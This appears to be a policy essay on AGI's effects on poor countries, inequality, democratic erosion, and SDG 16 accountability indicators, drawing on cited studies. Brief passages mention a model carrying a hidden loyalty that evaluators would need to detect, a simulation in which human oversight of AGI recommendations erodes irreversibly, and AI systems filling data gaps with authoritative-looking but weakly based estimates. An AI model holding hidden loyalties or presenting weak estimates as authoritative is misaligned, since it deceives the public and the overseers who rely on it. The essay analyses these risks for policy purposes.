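At an IMF workshop in December 2025, about 50 economists and AI experts considered a scenario closer to AGI. They assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s, and discussed what would happen if it spread slowly or quickly. In both cases they expected poorer countries to grow, but by less than rich ones. Barhoumi and colleagues report that, if AI spread quickly, participants expected manufacturing to return to rich countries and investment to leave places without reliable power or clear rules. They also expected rich countries to want fewer migrant workers, who now send home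 money that many poor families live on. These are informed judgements rather than calculations, but they cover effects that the model leaves out.

### Depending on someone else's AGI

A country that relies on foreign AI may have to accept whatever terms the supplier sets, and could lose access. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had not agreed to those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services after about a week.

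If a country's tax office, hospitals and power grid ran on foreign AGI, it might not cope with losing access, particularly if it had stopped training people to do the work. The supplier could then raise its prices a long way before the country would be better off without the AGI. The supplier's government could also demand something in return for continued access, such as mining rights or support in a diplomatic dispute, and the threat of a cutoff might be enough to get it.

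Governments already treat access to AI as something they can ration. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration cancelled it in May, days before companies had to comply. Countries planning data centres had no say in either decision.

Dependence on a foreign AI supplier can harm a country even if the supplier makes no threats. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that their safeguards may not fit local conditions. A safeguard designed to catch American bank fraud might miss a scam that uses East African mobile money. If the developer sees little profit in fixing this, a small country has few ways to make it do so. Its courts may also find it harder to force disclosure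 from a foreign supplier than from a domestic one.

A supplier's power has limits. American companies compete with one another and with Chinese ones, and a company that cut off one government would frighten its other customers. Chips the country had already bought would also keep working. But China can't yet replace American hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

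### Could AGI help poor countries catch up?

Open-weight models weaken two of the channels that favour rich countries. Suppliers cannot cut a country off, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are released. A hospital can also run one without sending patients' records abroad. Competition among companies offering the same model should also leave little excess profit. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised its American rivals in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model, which Cerutti and colleagues take as a sign that countries without the best chips can still make rapid progress.

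To use an open-weight AGI, a poor country would still need chips and electricity, or would have to rent computing power. It would also need someone to release the model. The UN panel expects governments to restrict access to the most powerful systems on security grounds, and open-weight AGI would carry serious risks of misuse (see "Could a small group use AGI to take or keep power?"). If open models stayed a few months behind the best private ones, the delay would hardly matter to a school or clinic, but it could matter a great deal to a company trying to invent a drug or design a chip before its competitors.

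Poor countries might gain most from cheap expertise, since they have so little of it now. A village without a doctor has more to gain from a competent AI doctor than a city with hundreds of specialists. There is already some evidence for this from trials:

- In Nigeria, secondary-school students who used an AI tutor after school for six weeks in 2024 scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test than those who did not, which is a large effect for such a short programme.
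- In a study of almost 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, staff with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study did not find a clear improvement in how patients felt afterwards.
- In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The UN panel credits the programme's success partly to an existing network of clinics that could treat the people it identified.

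Advice doesn't help everyone equally. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no clear effect on average. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. AGI might give better advice, but people would still need money and customers to act on it.

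Many people in poor countries farm, trade in markets or do other informal work that today's AI can't do. Even if AGI could control capable robots, low wages would protect these workers for a time. A robot that costs $10,000 a year would replace an American who earns $40,000 long before it replaced a Ugandan farmer who earns $1,000. But because AI can do little of their work, it also does little to raise their productivity, and AGI could still automate the export industries that might have offered them better jobs.

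*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) suggests that AI could harm informal workers without replacing them. If AI systems decided who got loans, insurance and contracts, they would favour people with digital records. A market trader who deals in cash might be a safe borrower but have no way to prove it, and without a loan she would never build up a record. Colonial economies exploited people for their labour, but Lechuga López and Lara fear that an economy run by AGI might leave such people out altogether. Their argument is theoretical, and some evidence points the other way. Phone records helped Togo find its poorest people, and Kenya's mobile-money service M-Pesa brought financial services to many people who had never had a bank account.

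Middle-income countries have taken up AI quickly. UNDP says AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But those countries have about 85% of the world's population, so by these figures roughly 12% of their people use AI, compared with about 28% in rich countries. Much of this use is probably in places like China, India and Brazil. They may catch up with rich countries while the poorest fall further behind, and an average for all developing countries could hide this.

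Health and education could also improve in a country whose income falls further behind. AGI might help a poor country cut child deaths and teach every child to read while its call centres closed and its garment exports shrank. Its people would live longer and learn more, but they would have less money to buy imports, including the AGI their clinics and schools had come to depend on.

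## Do inequality and weak institutions make each other worse?

If AGI widened inequality within and between countries, governments could use taxes, public services and competition law to reduce it. They would be less likely to do this if the people who gained most from AGI also gained influence over government. Inequality and weak institutions might then reinforce each other in a loop with five links.

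| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AGI's gains go mainly to its owners | Strong that a few people already own most wealth, but only theory on what AGI would add |
| Owners gain political influence | Mixed, with very little data on billionaires |
| Taxes and rules come to favour owners | Mixed: some tax systems already favour capital, but it is unclear why |
| Public services and oversight weaken | Strong correlation between inequality and democratic decline, mixed evidence that one causes the other |
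| Gains concentrate further | Mixed, and some cases point the other way |

No country has had AGI, so evidence about the complete loop is absent.

The loop could also be real but weak. Suppose AGI raises the owners' share of national income by 10 percentage points, and their extra influence then wins them another 5. If each later round is also half the size of the one before, the total rise approaches 20 points. If each round is a tenth the size of the one before, the total approaches about 11 points. If the rounds don't shrink, the owners' share keeps rising until they receive all national income.

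### Whose preferences become policy?

In the early 2000s the political scientist Martin Gilens collected American opinion polls on 1,779 proposed policy changes and checked whether each was adopted within four years. He compared the views of people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. When support among a poorer group and the affluent differed by more than ten percentage points, policy was in line with the views of the affluent and seemed unaffected by those of the poorer group. Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that average citizens had little or no independent influence on policy.

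Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this result comes from looking only at policies on which the groups disagreed. The invented figures below show how that can happen. They give the chance that a policy becomes law at each level of support among the poor.

| Support among the poor | Policies the affluent like more | Policies the poor like more | Both kinds together |
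|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | none | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | none | 35% | 35% |

For either kind of policy, 20 points more support among the poor raises the chance of success by 10 points. But the policies that the affluent like more succeed more often and tend to have less support among the poor. When a researcher combines the two kinds, the effects cancel out and the poor seem to have no influence, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

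Enns found the same pattern in Gilens's data. He also simulated a country in which rich and poor had equal influence. When he applied Gilens's method to the simulation, the estimated influence of the poor was about zero and that of the affluent was three times its true value.

Americans may still have unequal influence. The views of middle-income and affluent Americans are so similar (correlation 0.94) that a government could ignore one group and still appear to respond to it. Enns concludes that the data aren't enough to tell which income group policy follows. The data do suggest that policy follows both the general public and business groups.

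The data also leave out the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the correction much changed the political conclusion, since it still seems that "rich people rule". Enns agreed that influence probably rises steeply towards the top, but said that a study of the 90th percentile can't show this. He thinks the correction matters because people who believe politicians ignore them completely have no reason to take part in politics.

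Research beyond Gilens's data is also divided. In *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that policy generally reflected the preferences of the rich more closely, though the size of the difference depended heavily on the statistical model. If money were buying influence, the rich should have the largest advantage on economic policy, which affects their wealth directly, and in the United States, where campaigns rely on private donations. But the review found no significant difference between policy areas, and a smaller advantage in the United States than in other rich democracies. These results are evidence against a simple version of the loop, though they too provide little evidence about billionaires.

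Open disagreement between income groups is fairly rare now. According to one study in the review, the American middle class and the affluent took opposite sides on only about one policy in ten, and the affluent won 53% of the time when they did. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns agrees with Gilens that middle-income people often get what they want because richer people want it too. AGI could make these shared preferences less common. A software engineer and a shop assistant both want low unemployment, but someone who lives entirely on income from AGI might not care about it. If income groups disagreed more often, small differences in influence would matter much more than they do now.

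### Would taxes and rules favour the owners?

Carvalho's Oxford essay, *The political-economic risks of AI*, describes how the owners of AI companies might use their wealth to get favourable rules. Governments want growth and fear losing to China, so they exempt AI companies from some laws on land, energy and data. The companies then spend part of their profits on lobbying and political donations. As income tax revenue falls, governments have to negotiate with the companies over new taxes, which gives the companies a say in public spending. The companies could also punish critics by refusing them access to the best AI, or by secretly giving them a worse version, which would be hard to prove.

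AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. This spending shows that the industry wants influence, but not how much it gets, and the two sides partly offset each other.

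Some tax systems favoured machines over workers long before AGI. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25%, and software and equipment at about 5%. Lobbying may be part of the reason. But governments also keep taxes on capital low to encourage investment and to discourage owners from moving it abroad, so the low rate does not prove that those owners have political power.

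### What happens to tax revenue?

A government that relied on taxing wages could lose revenue without changing any tax rate. Suppose it taxes wages at 35% and income from capital at 15%. Its revenue as a share of national income is

0.35 × labour share + 0.15 × capital share.

If the labour share is 60%, government revenue is 27% of national income. If AGI reduces the labour share to 30%, revenue falls to 21%. The government loses more than a fifth of its revenue while more people may need its help.

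Growth could more than make up for this. If AGI also doubled national income, the government would collect 21% of an economy twice the size, about 56% more than before. It would collect as much as before if national income grew by about 29%. When national income doubles and the labour share halves, total wages stay the same, so the government could pay its teachers and nurses as before and still have money to support people who had lost their jobs.

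The result depends on the tax rate on capital, and therefore on politics. If the owners persuaded the government to cut that rate from 15% to 5%, revenue would be 14% of the doubled economy, or 28% of the old one, only slightly more than the original 27%. The tax cut would eliminate nearly all of the government's gain. Public services could stagnate in a booming economy because of a political decision, even though the country could easily afford to improve them.

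These tax rates are illustrative, and real governments also tax sales and property. Carvalho points out that the rich could also avoid tax by making what they need instead of buying it. A family that owns a car factory now pays taxes on its profits, its purchases and its employees' wages. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would buy and sell much less, and the government would have little to tax.

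### Countries without AI companies

A country that hosts no AI companies could lose tax revenue from wages without gaining AI profits to tax. Suppose its national income is 100, of which 60 goes to wages, taxed at 35%, and 40 to capital, taxed at 15%. The government collects 27. Local firms then replace half their labour with foreign AGI that costs as much as the workers did. Wages fall to 30, and the other 30 goes abroad. The government now collects 10.5 from wages and 6 from capital, so its revenue falls by 39% to 16.5.

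Competition between AI suppliers would help, but the government would get only a small part of the benefit. If the price of the AGI fell from 30 to 10, local firms would make an extra 20 in profit. A 15% tax on that would bring the government 3 more, for a total of 19.5, which is still 28% less than it had at the start.

The government could try to tax the foreign supplier, but Carvalho explains why that is difficult. An AI company can register its intellectual property with a subsidiary in a tax haven, which then charges the company's local subsidiary for using it. The fee cancels out most of the local subsidiary's profit, so the government has little to tax. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals moved 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

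The example is pessimistic because it assumes the displaced workers earn nothing and local output does not grow. If the workers found other jobs, or if cheap AGI helped local firms expand, revenue would recover. But the workers would probably need help with retraining and living costs first, when the government had the least money to provide it.

### Are unequal democracies more likely to erode?

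Inequality might also weaken the courts, legislatures and journalists that oversee a government. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) studies democratic erosion, in which elected leaders weaken the limits on their own power, for example by harassing journalists or undermining the courts. The data cover 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. A country counted as eroding if experts' ratings fell both for the checks that voters and civil society impose and for those that courts and legislatures impose. There were 23 periods of erosion, which lasted nine years on average.

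Rau and Stokes used a logit model to estimate how the risk of democratic erosion varied with income inequality after taxes and benefits. They estimated a 4% chance that a country as equal as Sweden would be going through erosion in any given year, compared with 8.4% for a country as unequal as the United States and 31% for one as unequal as South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

A positive association appeared in more than 100 versions of the analysis. It remained after accounting for national income, political polarisation and the age of the democracy, and when using wealth instead of income. Comparing each country with itself over time also showed the association, so fixed features such as geography or colonial history can't explain it. Older democracies were no safer than younger ones.

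This is strong evidence of a correlation, but it does not establish that inequality causes erosion. The loss of factory jobs could make incomes less equal and turn voters against established parties. Comparing a country with its own past does not rule this out, because the same country can lose factory jobs over time. Rau and Stokes think it unlikely that erosion caused the inequality, but they say the mechanism needs more research. The number of cases is small, and some political scientists doubt that experts' ratings capture trends in democracy accurately. Schechtl (2025) calls the wider research on inequality and democratic erosion inconclusive.

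The study is even less informative about AGI. Trammell and Patel suggested that full automation could push the Gini coefficient for income to 0.95. At that level, Rau and Stokes's simplest formula gives a yearly risk of about 80%. But no democracy in their data was nearly that unequal, so we have no reason to trust the formula there.

Their explanation also differs from the loop, in which the elite itself weakens oversight. They suspect that inequality leaves many voters resentful and polarised, and that these voters then elect leaders who promise to attack a corrupt elite. AGI could lead to either outcome, but the two need different responses, since limits on political donations would do little to stop a popular strongman.

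Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how oversight could weaken without a strongman or a greedy elite. Governments keep moving experts from long-term problems to visible crises until nobody has the skill to challenge AGI's recommendations. In Sahoo's simulation, this loss of oversight becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. The idea is plausible, but the timelines come from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real governments.

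### Do weaker democracies become more unequal?

Inequality and weak institutions make each other worse only if weaker institutions also increase inequality, and they do not always do so. Rau and Stokes point out that incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, although both presidents eroded democracy. Even right-wing leaders such as Hungary's Viktor Orbán and India's Narendra Modi have favoured more generous public spending than rival right-wing parties did.

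A 2015 study by Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy increases tax revenue as a share of the economy but has no robust effect on inequality. One possible reason is that some of the money goes to the middle class rather than the poor. Losing democracy might therefore leave inequality largely unchanged.

However, all these leaders needed people's support and work. A ruler with AGI might need neither (see "Why would rulers answer to citizens whose work they no longer need?"), so these cases may not be a good guide to how such a ruler would treat the poor.

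### The Oxford essay's worst case

Carvalho describes an extreme version of this loop, in which AI companies gain state backing and buy up suppliers of energy, chips and land. They also raise prices for customers who have replaced their staff with AI and can't easily switch back. Owners no longer need workers or much contact with them, so they stop supporting public schools, hospitals and eventually elections. Most people become poor, and some may not survive. He presents this as a tail risk rather than a prediction.

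Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments took people's land and children and suppressed their religions and political institutions. Many communities could no longer live as they had for centuries, and they also struggled to find a place in the new economy. Carvalho fears that AGI could similarly destroy the skills, habits and relationships that people need to support themselves. In a footnote, he gives the milder example of Japan's samurai, who lost their position when conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat the best swordsmen in the world.

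The analogy with colonisation is useful because it shows that a society can lose abilities it took centuries to build. But colonisers also used violence, seized land and brought diseases that killed huge numbers of people, while software that outcompetes an accountant does none of this. The analogy fits better if the owners of AGI also take people's land or use force against them, which are political acts that laws could forbid.

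Carvalho also claims that the breakdown could prevent the growth that AGI is supposed to bring. He expects people to stop learning skills that AI already has. For example, a student who reads that an AI beats 85% of human programmers may decide not to learn programming. The next generation is then less skilled, so firms automate more, and young people have fewer skilled adults to learn from. AI could overtake people partly because human skills had declined.

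This would reduce growth if AI replaced people before it could do their jobs well. If AGI could do nearly all cognitive work, output could keep rising even as human skills declined. Carvalho also expects GDP to shrink because rich families might have robots make what they need instead of buying it. GDP would then miss much of what the robots made, so a fall in GDP would not prove that the country was producing less. His argument is therefore more convincing about who would benefit from growth than about whether growth would happen.

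People may also improve in response to AI. Carvalho notes that after an AI beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human players studied its moves and changed how they played. In 2023 one of them beat a top Go program by exploiting its weaknesses.

### What could break the loop?

Elections are the most direct way to break this cycle, because people who lose from AGI would outnumber its owners. Money does not always decide the result. Gelman cites Andrew Cuomo, who lost New York's 2025 mayoral election despite support from many rich people. But angry voters may also choose a leader who weakens the courts, as Rau and Stokes's cases show. Elections therefore protect institutions only if voters have a better alternative.

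Competition could reduce the owners' profits and so how much they can spend on politics. If AGI became cheap to build, AI companies would have much less power over their customers and governments. Carvalho warns that the profits might then go to whoever sold the most popular services built on AGI, much as Google and Amazon earned more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment. Competition would not restore the value of people's work either.

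Unrest helped extend the vote in nineteenth-century Europe, but AGI could make strikes and protests less threatening to those in power. Unrest might also lead a government to choose repression over reform.

Finally, rich people have their own reasons to want order. They need courts to enforce contracts and protect their property, including data centres, which are expensive, easy to find and dependent on a working power grid. Elections also let rival groups of rich people compete for power without killing one another. Some rich people might therefore support taxes and welfare to keep society stable. But wanting order does not necessarily mean wanting equality, and they could instead protect themselves with private security and courts that served only them.

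The United States partly broke a similar loop more than a century ago. In the late nineteenth century, companies such as Standard Oil dominated whole industries and had great influence over politicians. Congress passed the first federal antitrust law in 1890, and the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. Two years later, constitutional amendments allowed a federal income tax and let voters, instead of state legislatures, choose senators. Elections, protests and divisions among the rich contributed to these reforms. The companies that the reformers opposed still needed millions of workers, which gave the reformers an advantage that people might lack under AGI.

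## Which SDG 16 targets are at stake, and can they hold anyone to account?

American reformers could use elections, courts and constitutional amendments against powerful companies at home. They would have no world government to work through if AGI weakened institutions in many countries at once. But all UN member states have promised, under Sustainable Development Goal 16, to build accountable institutions. That promise would help if official statistics revealed the damage and someone could make governments or AI companies respond.

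### Goals, targets and indicators

A goal is a broad aim, a target is a more specific promise under it, and an indicator is a statistic that tracks the target. Goal 16 has 12 targets and 24 indicators. Target 16.6, for example, is to "develop effective, accountable and transparent institutions at all levels". Its two indicators are how closely a government's spending matches its approved budget (16.6.1) and how many people were satisfied with their last experience of public services (16.6.2). None of the 169 targets across the 17 goals mentions AI.

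Countries report on the goals in two ways. National statistical offices send figures to UN agencies, which put them in a global database. Governments can also present a "voluntary national review" at an annual UN forum, and they decide when to present and what to include. According to UNDP, the 2025 reviews treated SDG 16 as central to the other goals, but some left out corruption, organised crime or global governance.

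### Progress by 2026

The world was on track to meet only 15% of the 139 targets that had enough data, according to the United Nations' *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026). Another 21% showed moderate progress, and 15% had gone backwards since 2015. In its separate *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), SDSN, a network of researchers that works under the UN Secretary-General, put Goal 16 among the four goals furthest off track.

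The official figures for Goal 16 are mixed. The global homicide rate fell by 14% between 2015 and 2024, about half the pace needed to halve it by 2030. The number of countries with a fully independent human rights institution rose from 70 in 2015 to 89, but did not grow in 2025. Killings of journalists, trade unionists and human rights defenders have risen in every region with data. In 2024, one of them was killed or abducted every ten hours on average.

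UN statisticians rate each target by how fast its indicators have changed. The UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026) shows that they use only 10 of the 24 indicators for Goal 16. The rating for equal access to justice (16.3) depends entirely on the share of prisoners awaiting trial or sentence. The rating for responsive decision-making (16.7) depends on how many members of parliament are women or aged 45 and under, so it would not change if a parliament let an AI company write its laws but kept the same members. The note lists no data for accountable institutions (16.6).

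Averaging can also hide a decline. Target 16.10 covers both public access to information and the safety of journalists and activists. If new information laws scored 4 out of 5 ("on track") and rising killings scored 0, the target would score 2 ("marginal progress").

### Would the indicators show the harm?

The table matches the main dangers of unchecked AGI with the targets they threaten. The figures come from the United Nations and the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

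| Target | Possible harm from AGI | Official indicators | Would they show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 Equal access to justice | People can't effectively challenge an AI's decision | Prisoners without a sentence (31%); victims who report violence; people with a dispute who reach a court or similar body | Partly. The last indicator could show that fewer people reach a tribunal, but not that the tribunal can't examine the AI |
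| 16.5 Less corruption | Owners of AGI buy influence over policy | People and firms that paid a bribe or received a request for one | No |
| 16.6 Accountable institutions | Agencies can't explain or correct their decisions | Spending compared with budget (10.2% average deviation); satisfaction with services | No, and satisfaction could rise |
| 16.7 Responsive decisions | Rulers stop listening to people whose work they don't need | Make-up of parliaments, the civil service and courts; people who think they have a say in government (under half) | Partly, if people notice |
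| 16.8 Developing countries' voice | A few countries and companies set the rules for AGI | Developing countries' share of members and votes in international organisations | No |
| 16.10 Access to information | Governments and suppliers keep AI systems secret | Attacks on journalists and activists; access-to-information laws (141 countries) | Mostly not |
| 10.4 Policies for greater equality | Income moves from workers to owners of AI | Labour share of GDP (52.6%); how far taxes and benefits reduce inequality | Yes |

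The bribery figures could improve while corruption gets worse. In the median low-income country, 27% of people who dealt with an official paid a bribe or were asked for one, compared with 9% in the median high-income country. Software that issues driving licences can't take bribes, so automation might benefit poor people. But the UN Statistics Division acknowledges that the surveys behind these figures can't capture "grand corruption" among political and business elites. If an AI company paid a minister to win the licensing contract, officials could take fewer bribes but much more money in total.

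Indicator 16.8.1, which also appears under Goal 10 as 10.6.1, measures developing countries' share of members and votes in bodies such as the UN General Assembly, the World Bank and the IMF. It does show some unequal power, since developing countries make up about three-quarters of the IMF's members but have less than 40% of the votes. But the indicator would not change if a few governments and companies agreed on rules for AGI among themselves. Developing countries could even gain votes at the IMF while losing any say over the technology their economies depended on.

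The number of information laws is a poor measure of whether people get information. When researchers sent identical requests to authorities in 76 countries, 38% of the requests received no real answer and only 42% led to full disclosure. In a UNESCO survey, the share of responding countries that said their oversight body could enforce the law fell from 82% in 2023 to 62% in 2025, but different countries answered each year, so enforcement may not have weakened. The laws can also exempt trade secrets, which would shield the workings of a supplier's AI from disclosure.

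The share of people who think they have a say is a better test of whether rulers still listen, but it would show a decline slowly because the UN's figures, which cover 83 countries, combine surveys from 2015 to 2025. In Europe and North America the share is only about a third, so it has less room to fall there. People might also think they had influence because a persuasive government chatbot told them so.

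### The labour share as a warning

The labour share is the most useful of these indicators for AGI, because it would collapse in the models of full automation. It fell from 53.0% of world GDP in 2015 to 52.6% in 2025. The United Nations calculates that this fall costs each worker $196 a year, adjusted for price differences between countries. The change is far too small to be a sign of AGI, and the sharpest drop came in 2023, when wages had not caught up with inflation.

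The UN's rating would waste much of this information. For an indicator without a numerical goal for 2030, the statisticians calculate

annual change = (latest value / first value)^(1/years) − 1.

For the labour share this is (52.6 / 53.0)^(1/10) − 1, or about −0.08% a year. Any fall counts as "regression", so a collapse to 30% would get the same label as the 0.4-point drop so far. To count as "on track", the share would have to rise by at least 2% a year, from 53% in 2015 to about 71% in 2030. Governments would do better to watch the labour share itself rather than these labels.

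The labour share also can't show how many people receive the income from capital. The Goal 10 indicators on relative poverty and on income growth among the poorest 40% would help, but they depend on household surveys, which usually miss the very rich.

### When satisfaction rises and accountability falls

Suppose a welfare agency decides 100,000 claims a year. It approves 80,000 and refuses 20,000, including 2,000 that it should have approved. It then buys an AI system that decides each claim in a day instead of two months. The system approves the same number of claims and wrongly refuses the same number, but people it refuses usually get a standard letter instead of specific reasons, so fewer know what to challenge.

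| | Officials decide | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approved claimants who are satisfied | 70% | 85% |
| Refused claimants who are satisfied | 20% | 10% |
| **All claimants who are satisfied** | **60%** | **70%** |
| Refused claimants who get specific reasons | 18,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrong refusals that the tribunal corrects | 800 | 150 |

Four in five claimants get their money sooner, a real improvement that raises overall satisfaction by ten points. But the number of wrong refusals that stand rises from 1,200 to 1,850. The agency might even cite the fall in appeals as proof that its decisions had become more accurate. Surveying refused claimants separately would reveal the problem, because their satisfaction halves.

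The official version of indicator 16.6.2 is a still weaker test, because it covers only healthcare, education and "government services", which here means identity documents and the registration of births, marriages and deaths. UNDP (2023) explains that these services matter in every country and that national surveys often ask about them. Benefit decisions don't count, so neither the Dutch childcare scandal nor Robodebt would have affected the indicator.

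Some countries ask broader questions. Statistics Korea reports how satisfied people were with the public services they had used in the past 12 months, which could include benefits. A question this broad would produce the misleading rise in the example. The UN's definition also leaves out anyone who did not use a service in the past year, according to metadata reproduced by the Uganda Bureau of Statistics. A person who gave up on a confusing automated application might therefore never be counted.

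The more detailed questions wouldn't fill the gap. For healthcare, they cover access, cost, facilities, equal treatment and the doctor's attitude, according to a copy of the definition in *Compare national and global data*. None covers whether patients could get reasons for a decision or appeal it. The UN often lacks even these answers. Its healthcare figures for 148 countries draw on a Gallup poll about whether good care is available locally, rather than about people's last visit. For government services, it has data from only 46 countries.

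Governments could fix much of this by publishing how many refused claimants got specific reasons, how long appeals took and how many succeeded. These figures would also need careful reading, because a high success rate on appeal may mean that the agency makes many mistakes, or that only people with very strong cases manage to appeal.

### A promise without penalties

Goal 16 provides some of the information that accountability requires, and the voluntary reviews get governments to explain their conduct a little, but neither brings consequences. The 2030 Agenda, the resolution that contains the goals, lets each government set its own national targets and imposes no court hearing, fine or loss of rights on governments that miss them.

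Companies have no obligations under the goals. The Agenda only calls on businesses to apply their "creativity and innovation" to problems of sustainable development. An AI company could help a government spy on its opponents while advertising its support for the goals. This would not breach SDG 16, although it might break national law.

In March 2025 a representative of the United States, which has the most leading AI companies, told the UN General Assembly that the country "rejects and denounces" the Sustainable Development Goals. An SDSN press release in WAME's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) describes the United States as actively opposed to the goals, although most member states remain committed.

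The data needed to hold anyone to account is also at risk. Development aid fell by 23% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and many poorer countries rely on aid to pay for surveys. Of 135 countries carrying out national statistical plans, only 80 had fully funded them, down from 95 a year earlier. The United Nations also warns that AI systems fill gaps in official data with estimates that look authoritative but may be based on little evidence. A country that could not afford its own surveys might end up relying on an AI company's estimates to find out whether AI was harming its people.

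### Have the goals changed what governments do?

In the largest review of this question, published in 2022, Frank Biermann and colleagues assessed more than 3,000 studies of the goals' political effects. They found that governments, companies and campaigners had adopted the goals' vocabulary but had rarely changed laws, budgets or institutions because of them. The review covers research published up to early 2021, so it could not capture slower effects.

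In another 2022 study, Maya Bogers and colleagues examined how 276 international organisations linked to one another online. The organisations had separated further into groups that each worked on their own issues, although the goals' designers had hoped that a shared agenda would bring them closer together. This is a poor precedent for responding to AGI, which would affect tax, employment, policing and the courts at the same time.

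More recent evidence on reporting is a little more encouraging. IISD's *A Decade Lost* cites a September 2025 UN report which found that 56% of countries published data on at least one SDG 16 target, up from 23% in 2019. UNDP adds that governments are including the targets in national plans and investing in better data. But better reporting has not yet clearly improved institutions. Governments choose what to put in their reviews, and many would have made some of these reforms anyway.

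Supporters of the goals reply that a promise can matter without a penalty, because people with real powers can use it. National auditors are the best example. By 2019, audit offices in more than 70 countries had examined whether their governments were ready to carry out the goals. An auditor could also cite target 16.6 when asking why a ministry bought an AI system whose decisions can't be explained. Many auditors have a legal right to see a ministry's files, a right no UN official has.

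Courts sometimes cite the goals too. In 2019 India's Supreme Court discussed them in a judgment that suspended the environmental clearance for an airport in Goa. But the court's power came from Indian law, and the judges let the project go ahead the following year. Campaigners can compare a government's promises with its record and collect data that the government would rather not publish. Sourek, Silva-Leander and colleagues (2025) include a chapter on supporting such unofficial data, whose title also refers to "existential threats" to the civil-society groups involved.

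The reply is convincing for countries with independent auditors, courts and campaigners, whose work the goals can strengthen. It is much less convincing where a government has already silenced them, because the goals can't replace them. AGI could make silencing them easier.

### Should AI shape the goals after 2030?

Formal UN talks on what will follow the Sustainable Development Goals are due to begin in 2027, according to SDSN. *People, Power, and AI* (June 2026), by Claire Melamed and Paul Ladd, argues that AI should shape those talks. Melamed works for the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, and Ladd for the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but the paper gives their own views. They think UN debates focus too much on extreme dangers or the spread of AI to poorer countries, and neglect how AI is already affecting societies.

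Melamed and Ladd identify four challenges. AI could make growth more unequal, make public services less accountable, weaken trust in shared information, and use too much energy, water and minerals. They warn that very rapid adoption could produce "a level of inequality not seen for centuries". Earlier development policy assumed that countries would benefit if they spread technology and taught people to use it. Melamed and Ladd doubt this is enough when a few companies control the technology and it may replace the workers governments have just trained.

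Under Melamed and Ladd's proposals, governments would need public oversight and enough skill to supervise private suppliers, as well as better services. In the welfare example, the agency could not claim success on faster payments alone. The proposals also call for new goals to build in competition and redistribution early, protect trusted institutions, and measure harm in close to real time. These are sensible answers to the weaknesses of the current indicators, especially their reliance on old surveys.

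But Melamed and Ladd's paper does not draft any targets or indicators, and it offers no way to make governments or companies comply. They see the goals as a signal of what governments and people value rather than a policy blueprint. They deliberately focus on present-day AI and leave aside autonomous weapons and threats to humanity's existence. Their case for early action would be even stronger for AGI, which could change economies faster. However, a signal would do little to restrain a company or ruler that no longer depended on public approval.

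A tougher agreement would be hard to negotiate. Governments usually adopt such agendas by consensus, so those that oppose the goals or host AI companies could weaken the text. Governments could still agree on modest targets, such as a right to specific reasons for any automated public decision and a right to appeal it to a person.

New indicators would also take time. When the current system began, nearly 40% of the indicators had no agreed method, and statisticians needed years to develop one for each. If the next set took as long, some figures would not be ready until well into the 2030s, possibly after AGI had arrived. Countries could start sooner with records that agencies and tribunals already keep, such as the number of refusals, appeals and overturned decisions.

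## What could keep AGI accountable and spread its gains?

With better statistics, governments could see that AI was harming people, but they would need laws, taxes and treaties to prevent the harm. Some of the proposed measures already apply to today's AI. Nobody has tried any of them on AGI, so much of the evidence comes from older issues such as pollution, oil money and foreign aid.

### Who should test the models?

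Independent evaluators test a model on behalf of people who don't profit from it. To find a hidden loyalty in the model, they would probably need to see its internal workings and training data, which companies rarely show outsiders.

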